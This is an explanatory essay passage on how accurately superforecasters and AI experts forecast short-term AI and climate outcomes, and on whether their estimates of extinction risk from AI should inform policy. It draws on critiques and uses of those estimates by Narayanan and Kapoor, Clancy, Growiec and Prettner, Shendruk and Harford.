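| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all 38 questions, however, the groups were almost equally accurate. One reason is that experts had been too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Experts expected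 faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules work well for such questions. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the medians showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

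Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, and this is the most important finding for deciding whether to defer to the superforecasters. The argument for trusting them assumes that people who are good at short-range questions are also better judges of extinction risk. If so, the most accurate participants might have leaned towards low or high estimates, but they didn't lean either way. This evidence is limited, because there were only 38 questions and the groups' scores were very close, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed.

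The AI results on their own are a reason to move somewhat towards the experts, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how far. Suppose a reader begins by trusting both groups equally, which gives an average of about 1.7% for extinction from AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, says to multiply the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. For the Olympiad this is

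8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7.

With odds of 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts, the reader's estimate rises to about 2.4%. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 and an estimate just under 3%. This overstates the evidence, because faster-than-expected AI progress probably caused all four surprises.

This calculation can't give the reader an estimate above 3%, because that was the experts' own median. It also assumes that people who are better at predicting benchmark results are better at predicting extinction. An AI expert could correctly predict that models would soon win mathematical medals but be wrong about whether they would try to kill people or be able to.

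Some forecasters with excellent records outside the tournament are more worried than the typical superforecaster. One reader noticed that the forecasting team Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus had both stood out two years running in Alexander's annual prediction contests, and both gave higher estimates of AI risk. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample and that the forecasters might share a social circle. Still, their estimates make it harder to treat 0.38% as the view of good forecasters in general.

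Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast was also too low. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

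Not every group of forecasters made this mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%; the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on programming and simple computer tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and it hasn't had one.

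## Should policy rely on any of these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should use neither the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI nor the experts'. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on their website AI as Normal Technology, they argue that these estimates are guesses. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts. But they think a government that stops people from doing something, such as releasing an AI model for anyone to download, owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's unexplained number isn't good enough.

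### Where a probability could come from

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer can look at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Wars and treaties are harder to forecast, but they still resemble earlier wars and treaties. Nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any of these helps predict whether someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

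A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has directly observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming. No equivalent theory exists for AI. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

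The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind, but they use its results as evidence against relying on judgment. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' ran from about zero to 1%. An AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th therefore differ by a factor of at least 100. Comparing the high end of one group with the low end of the other is bound to produce a large gap, but the AI experts' own range covers a factor of 48. Narayanan and Kapoor were also unimpressed by the participants' written reasons, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

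Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, still uses past cases. He collected sets of events that an AI takeover might plausibly belong to and used them to choose a starting probability. He admits that the work "lacks the ideal level of theoretical grounding" and encourages readers to adjust his numbers by intuition. Someone who picked different events would get a different starting probability, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

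### Two forecasters nobody could tell apart

People who favour the superforecasters' estimates can reply that the superforecasters' record justifies relying on them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody would believe a prediction that aliens will land within a year, even from someone who was excellent at predicting elections. They also argue that even a very long record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

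Their argument uses two common scoring rules. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*:

- the logarithmic score is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and higher is better;
- the Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and lower is better.

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too, but never reports a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

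The numbers are so large because G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and being wrong costs G almost nothing. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and, as usual, doesn't happen. F's logarithmic score is −0.001 and G's is −0.010. But a forecaster who gives 80% on an ordinary question scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, so luck on ordinary questions hides the difference. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is about 0.000025 per question with the logarithmic score. With the Brier score it is only about 0.00000033, because squaring a small error makes it smaller still. Roughly,

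questions needed ≈ variance of the scores ÷ (F's average advantage)².

Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1, which gives 160 million questions for the logarithmic score and 900 billion for the Brier score.

Much of this difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answered the same ones, as participants in the tournament did, they would get identical scores on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, telling them apart would then take about 100,000 questions with either score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Someone could run a study of that size on rare events such as bank failures or factory explosions, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". They are right about the tournament, though, because it had far too few questions to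 detect the exaggeration, and being good at forecasting factory explosions might not make someone good at forecasting extinction.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are inflated. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a reason to give higher estimates when they are unsure, because they receive an infinite penalty if they give 0% to something that then happens, while exaggerating a tiny risk barely affects their score.

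These explanations fit the AI experts better than the superforecasters. Few of the tournament's superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup, and their medians show that they were willing to go far below 1%. The infinite penalty can't explain their figures for 2100 either, because FRI used reciprocal scoring for those questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the superforecasters' estimates may be vast overestimates. That could be true, but it's hard to see what estimate would count as evidence against inflation if 0.38% doesn't.

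Giving a high estimate also isn't always a mistake. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or practically zero should report the average, 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scoring rules reward people for reporting this average, and suggest that the median of a person's range might be closer to what they really believe. But a government comparing the cost of a disaster with the cost of preventing it needs the average.

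If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because research on other subjects has found that trained generalists forecast better than specialists. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that a good record on other subjects doesn't carry over to forecasting AI extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, since they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader agreed, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high, which seems right because the size of the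 risk doesn't depend on who has the burden of proof.

Another reader pointed out that a government couldn't learn what any particular policy would achieve from p(doom) alone, even if the estimate were accurate. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. Some superforecasters may have given low estimates partly because they expected governments to take precautions against AI. A government that used those estimates as a reason to do nothing would be making the same mistake.

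### Why people want numbers anyway

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, who had worked for FRI, argued in a published reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone who argues about policy makes predictions, and that people who avoid numbers state theirs in vaguer language. Narayanan and Kapoor say the risk may be "negligible" and claim that restrictions would increase it, without saying by how much. But numbers can be misunderstood too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered some experts.

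Narayanan and Kapoor had also complained that a repeat of the tournament might give different results. According to the Metaculus reply, this is an advantage, because changes in a forecast can be informative. In December 2021, forecasters on the site gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. This rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers and magazines were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but those forecasters could watch events for weeks and then find out whether they were right, which nobody can do with a forecast of extinction.

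The reply's best point was that policymakers can learn more from the warning signs forecasters identify than from the exact p(doom). FRI has tried to find such signs. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change participants' views on AI risk. A government could watch for these events without deciding whose estimate to believe. Watching for them may not end the disagreement, though, since even the best short-term questions in FRI's 22-person follow-up were expected to close very little of the gap.

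Karger makes a more modest case for numbers, as a shared reference point. He notes in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people at congressional hearings on AI often assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think it is. He compares the tournament to the regular surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used since the 1960s to track expectations about inflation. The comparison is limited because economists soon learn the actual inflation rate.

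Karger also accepts some of the critics' arguments. He says that nobody really knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that a policymaker would find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online and easier to use an analyst's explanation of how something might go wrong. In 2024 he said he hadn't yet seen policymakers use forecasts that came without good explanations.

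### What people have concluded from the numbers

The tournament's figures seem easier to find in economics papers than in government documents. One policy proposal that does use probabilities is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It supports its claim of a "broad consensus" about the danger with Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of catastrophe, Dario Amodei's 10–25%, and the 38% of surveyed AI researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so the other 62% gave less than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore survey figures like these because they come without explanations.

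The tournament's biological forecasts have had a more careful use. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether it is good to speed up science if this also brings forward the day when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. Faster science makes people richer and helps them live longer, and he compares these benefits with the dangers forecast in the tournament:

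| Once such viruses are possible | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |

If extinction is left out, faster science is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about 0.13% to 0.15% a year to the risk of death. Both groups' forecasts are well below that, so their 18-fold disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If extinction is included, the disagreement matters a lot. On the experts' forecasts, pausing science would be better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of everyone's present well-being. On the superforecasters' forecasts, that future would have to be worth more than about 20,000 to 90,000 such years.

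Clancy gives a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One reason is that the third of participants most worried about AI also gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or supervolcano, by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with these risks, so he suspects that some people are pessimistic about everything. He also found an older study in which biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and there seems to have been one. He admits this is scant evidence.

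Clancy is more than 90% confident that faster science is good for the world. But he declines to combine all his probabilities into a final answer about extinction, because he distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience. He recommends treating preventing extinction as a separate goal that deserves its own effort. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want, although Clancy reaches this position by using the forecasts and checking where the disagreement matters.

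Growiec and Prettner, who named their 0.38% scenario "Nothing Ever Changes", reach a much more drastic conclusion. In their main case, AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and a government acting for everyone's benefit should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. The superforecasters' 0.38% looks only slightly too high. But the 0.28% applies once AI has taken over the important decisions, while the 0.38% also covers futures in which that never happens. With the inputs the economists chose for the superforecasters, the probability of doom after a takeover is

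0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%,

which is far above the limit, although part of that risk would come later.

The limit depends on how much society dislikes risk. It rises from 0.28% to 45% with somewhat less risk aversion and falls to about 0.001% with somewhat more. The highest and lowest limits differ by a factor of about 40,000, so the assumption about risk aversion matters far more than the eightfold gap between the tournament's two groups.

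Using the risks they assign to the superforecasters, Growiec and Prettner also calculate that people in a rich, fully automated economy would give up about 94% of their consumption every year to remove the danger, even with the lower risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about this kind of reasoning, in which even a small probability justifies almost any expense because the possible loss is so large. The case for spending more than the tiny amount now spent doesn't depend on the 94% figure, but a government would need much better evidence before acting on a figure like that.

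### The argument in autumn 2026

The dispute reached a wider audience after Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) redrew the tournament's chart of extinction estimates for her newsletter, Not-Ship. Answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, and the highest median, 4.75%, came from general experts on existential risk. She called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and quoted Narayanan and Kapoor in support. In her view, neither taking the median of many hunches nor running the tournament again would help.

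The chart shows that people disagree enormously, but the range from 0% to 75% depends on the few most extreme answers in each group. Most superforecasters gave 1% or less. Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, and points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including deepfake scams and a self-driving car that hit a child. Those harms deserve attention however large the risk of extinction is, but they aren't evidence that the risk is small. Her article also shows how easily these figures get distorted, since she turned Hubinger's "next decade" into a deadline of 2030.

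The economics writer Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what people are trying to achieve when they exchange these estimates. Some predictions are small talk, and others are bids for attention or a better reputation. Even an accurate forecast meant to help with a decision can address the wrong question. Harford tells the story of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but didn't think seriously about what form it would take. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have been unprepared for laptops and game consoles.

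A government that somehow knew the risk of extinction was exactly 3% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered virus, an AI that escapes human control or something nobody has thought of. Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller losses of money and life, as FRI's AIRO dashboard does, because people can check those forecasts and may learn something about the larger risks. He wants serious discussion of how to regulate AI and how to stop it from killing everyone, but doubts that "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to begin. The tournament's participants wrote down how they thought a disaster might happen and what might prevent it. Those arguments would be a better starting point, but people who cite the tournament usually quote only the percentages.
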